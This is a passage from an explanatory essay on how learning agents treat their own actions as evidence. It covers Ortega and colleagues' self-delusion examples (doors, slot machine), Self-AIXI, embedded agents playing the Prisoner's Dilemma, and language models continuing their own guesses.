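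The woman with the two bills may reason similarly. She thinks she would have $5 if she took the $5, and people who take $5 bills do end up with $5. If someone asked her to suppose that only a blind person would take it, she could do so for the sake of argument without changing her mind about what the bill would be worth to her. But Demski hasn't yet constructed an agent that works like this. He hopes the two kinds of expectation would come to agree as the agent learned from experience, and leaves open which rules would make that happen without also forcing the agent to believe the proof about the bridge.

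## Do systems that learn to predict also need to set their own actions apart?

The programs in the five-and-ten problem and at the troll's bridge had an explicit rule for comparing actions. A system can also act without such a rule by learning from records of what people did and predicting what they would do next. For example, a system trained on thousands of recorded drives can predict a driver's next action, and it can drive a car if we connect its predictions to the steering wheel. Language models start out similarly, by learning to predict the next word in texts that people wrote.

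A system that learns to drive by predicting recorded drives predicts its own next action just as it predicts the traffic. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain how this goes wrong. When a recorded driver brakes, there is probably something ahead, even if the camera shows nothing, because the driver may have seen it. But if the system itself brakes and treats this as one more event in the record, it will infer that there is something ahead, although it saw nothing. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

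### Two doors

Their main example can be explained with two doors. One hides a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right door. The system learns from records of which door she opened and what she found, but the records don't mention that she knew where the prize was.

In the records, the expert opens each door half the time and always finds the prize. The system therefore learns that she has a 50% chance of opening door 1, and that the prize is certain to be behind whichever door she opens. Both predictions are correct for the expert.

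Now the system has to choose a door itself. Its prediction is 50% for each, so it picks at random and opens door 1. If it counts this as an observation, it asks how likely an expert would be to open door 1 in each arrangement:

P(prize behind 1 | door 1 opened) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

If it counts the act as an intervention, it allows for the fact that it would have been equally likely to open door 1 wherever the prize was:

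P(prize behind 1 | do(open door 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

On the first calculation, the system is certain that it will find the prize whichever door it opens. Half the time, it finds a frog instead. An expert would open a door only if the prize were behind it, but the system isn't an expert. Its reasoning is like Professor Procrastinate's when he thinks that he would accept the invitation only if he had become reliable.

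### Losing and growing more confident

Ortega and colleagues' second example shows why a few frogs may not correct the system's mistake. A slot machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert in the records knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The system imitates her without knowing which arm is best.

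Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 isn't the best. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. If the system counts its own pull as evidence, the two effects combine to *double* the odds that arm 3 is the best. These are the probabilities if it keeps pulling arm 3 and losing:

| Losing pulls of arm 3 | Chance that arm 3 is best, counting pulls as observations | The same, counting pulls as interventions |
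|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. When the system counted its pulls as observations, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only five of the 20 rounds. When it counted its pulls as interventions, it pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. Six short runs can't show how often the error occurs, but the arithmetic explains why losing doesn't correct it.

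The system would be right to expect the prize behind the door it opens if opening the door caused the prize to be there. The two calculations also agree if the system can see everything the expert saw, because it then learns nothing new from her choice. Ortega and colleagues think that in many practical settings the system observes enough to make the effect small.

Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually avoid the problem without thinking about it, because they treat the action as an input, like Alexei's button presses. The system therefore never estimates how probable its own action was. Ortega and colleagues also mention a possible parallel in people. The brain sends a copy of each movement command to the senses, which may be how it avoids mistaking its own movements for outside events, and why people can't tickle themselves.

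### Teaching the difference

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the system act during training while an expert watches. The system chooses a door, and then the expert, who knows where the prize is, names the door she would have opened. Training penalizes the system for giving her choice a low probability, whichever door it chose. They call this *counterfactual teaching*. For events outside the system's control, such as what is behind the door, they use *factual teaching*, which penalizes the system for giving a low probability to what happened.

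Over many games, the system finds a frog half the time and learns to assign the prize a probability of 0.5. In longer games, it also learns that its own earlier moves don't help predict what the expert would do next, so it stops using them as evidence.

This needs an expert who can respond to the situations the system gets itself into, so old records aren't enough. If the recorded expert opened door 2 and the system chooses door 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't continue with another record that starts with door 1, because the expert in that record opened door 1 when the prize was there. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from records alone an open problem.

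*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tests a simpler treatment, training a model further on its own attempts, in a padlock game with a code of 15 settings. The model can learn to work out the first ten settings, but the last five depend on something only the experts know. The experts always choose those five correctly, so the model learns from their games to expect that its own choices will be correct too. Further training on the model's own games reduced this delusion, which makes sense because those games include its wrong guesses. But the game was built to produce the error, so the result doesn't show how common the error is elsewhere.

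### An agent that forecasts its own later choices

Some theorists have taken the opposite approach and deliberately designed agents that predict their own actions. These designs start from AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans its whole future. No real computer could run it. Like Alexei, AIXI treats its actions as inputs and has no beliefs about what it will do.

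In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces most of the planning with self-prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having one set of beliefs about its environment and a separate set about its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. It evaluates each action by adding the immediate reward it expects to the later rewards it expects if it then behaves as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest total.

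This is close to how a sophisticated chooser would handle the professor's invitation. Predicting its own actions also helps the agent plan further ahead. At first it looks only one step ahead. Once it has learned to predict that it will also look one step ahead next time, it is in effect looking two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually behaves as well as an agent that plans fully.

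Self-AIXI avoids the mistake with the doors because its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, so opening door 1 doesn't change its beliefs about the prize. It can also work out the immediate result of an action it is certain not to take, because each of its hypotheses about the environment covers every action. Predicting how it would behave afterwards is harder, because it has to update its beliefs about its policy on having taken the action. If every policy it considers rules the action out, that update again requires dividing by zero.

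One weak point of the proof is that it requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's real policy is among those it considers possible. This is hard to arrange because the policy depends on the agent's beliefs, so adding it to the list of possibilities can change the beliefs and hence the policy. Catt and colleagues didn't show that it could be done. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that it could, using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device.

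The proof also assumes, roughly, that predicted behaviour is not much further from optimal after an unusual action than after a usual one. Meulemans and colleagues found that a version of this assumption fails for beliefs weighted by simplicity in the standard way. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also criticizes Catt and colleagues' assumptions, and proposes that Self-AIXI should occasionally act at random. The paper argues that this makes Self-AIXI nearly optimal in the long run without ad hoc assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant considered the same kind of exploration for the five-and-ten problem.

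### One set of beliefs about oneself and the world

Meulemans and colleagues' own agents don't keep the two sets of beliefs separate. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that includes the agent, so the agent's actions are evidence about the rest of it. The agents therefore follow evidential decision theory. The researchers chose this approach partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and resembles current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

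In one of their examples, two such agents with the same beliefs play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent thinks its opponent is either an exact copy of itself or unrelated. Cooperating is better by 1 against a copy, because both agents will make the same choice. Defecting is better by 1 against an unrelated opponent, whatever that opponent does. So an agent cooperates when it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

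Suppose, with invented numbers, that each starts out 10% sure that the other is a copy, and that an unrelated opponent has a 50% chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. Both agents defect at first, and each time they match, a copy becomes more likely:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opponent is a copy | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% |

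They both cooperate in the fifth round and in every round after that. If their initial suspicion had been too weak compared with the chance of an unrelated opponent that always defects, they would have defected forever.

These agents use their own actions as evidence, as the deluded system does, but with better reason, because the correlation between an agent and its copy still holds when the agent chooses. An expert's choice of door is also correlated with the location of the prize, but that correlation breaks when an ignorant system does the choosing. Whether a system's action is good evidence therefore depends on whether the correlation still holds when the system itself is acting. The system with the slot machine doesn't account for this, because all its hypotheses treat whoever pulls the arms as an expert and so lack a grain of truth about the system itself.

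Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions come to match what happens, including its own actions. In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, the agents end up in a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs and experiences nothing that contradicts them. They also show how to construct beliefs with a grain of truth, using reflective oracles or an alternative of their own. These results are about ideal agents that no one could build.

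### What they expect from actions they won't take

The agents also need a *grain of uncertainty*, which means they give every possible sequence of actions and events a probability above zero. Considering a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition. Every action then has a conditional value. But as an agent learns which actions it takes, the probability of the actions it avoids can shrink towards zero, and their value then depends on which unlikely hypotheses are left.

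The man who always takes the $5 shows how much room this leaves. Let ε be the small chance he gives to taking the $10. Here are two sets of beliefs he could have:

| | Takes the $5 and gets $5 | Takes the $10 and gets $10 | Takes the $10 and gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 − ε | ε | 0 |
| Suspicious | 1 − ε | 0 | ε |

Given that he takes the $10, he expects $10 on the trusting beliefs and nothing on the suspicious ones, however small ε is. If he is suspicious, he will therefore keep taking the $5. As ε shrinks to zero, both sets of beliefs approach the same correct prediction, that he takes the $5 and gets $5. Meulemans and colleagues fill in the missing conditional probabilities by taking a limit like this one, but the answer depends on which sequence of beliefs we use.

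Meulemans and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. When agents have to learn what rewards their actions bring, any fixed way of behaving can be an equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs about the alternatives. A curious agent might take the $10 to find out what happens, but the paper cites earlier work showing that curiosity often isn't enough if the agent is convinced that trying would be a disaster. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need more active exploration.

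They also define a stricter equilibrium, in which the agents share a given set of probabilities for what else would be true given each untaken action. An agent considering such an action infers that it must be in a universe other than the real one, and uses these probabilities to work out which. This makes the reasoning behind "I'd have to be blind!" a formal rule. The rule gives sensible answers only if whoever supplies the probabilities has already decided which differences should come with the act.

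### Language models: talking about choices and making them

Ortega and colleagues apply their argument to language models with an imaginary fast-food assistant. The assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu has tacos, but the next time she asks, it says cheeseburgers again. In text written by people, a confident statement about a menu is a sign that the writer has seen it. Once the model's own guess is part of the text it is continuing, the guess looks like the same kind of evidence. Later training a model on text that models have written may reinforce such guesses.

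The conversation is an illustration, not a test of a real model. Most current language models also aren't trained only to predict. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers usually follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning, which gives a model experience of what happens after its own outputs. The padlock result suggests that such experience can help, but it came from a small game and a different form of training.

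A language model's answers to written decision problems are weak evidence about whether it sets its own actions apart. A model that has read enough philosophy could explain why people take one box or two in Newcomb's problem by continuing a familiar kind of argument. It could also explain correctly that a door picked at random has a 50% chance of hiding the prize, yet when playing the game itself, it might still treat its own pick as evidence of where the prize is, as if an expert had chosen the door. Even though the same network produces both the explanation and the choice, it may not use the same reasoning for both. To check, an experimenter would have to compare the model's written answer with the predictions it makes after its own moves.

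The same caution applies when someone asks a model what change to the question would have changed its answer. The model may give a plausible reply because its training data included many explanations of similar decisions. We can check the reply by making the change and asking again.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is worth changing an agent's surroundings to test what it responds to. In the study, two simple game-playing agents, not language models, each walked through a T-shaped maze to find a reward at one end. When sand on the floor always meant that the reward was on the left, and grass that it was on the right, both agents went to the reward about 99% of the time or more. The experimenters then moved the reward without changing the floor to match. One agent still found it more than 99% of the time, but the other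 found it only about half the time, because it had been following the floor. If that agent could talk and had said "I'd have gone right if the reward had been on the right" before the reward was moved, its record would have supported the claim.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that a useful model of the world must predict both which observations occur together and what an intervention would change. For a system that learns from people's behaviour, this includes distinguishing its own actions from theirs in its record.
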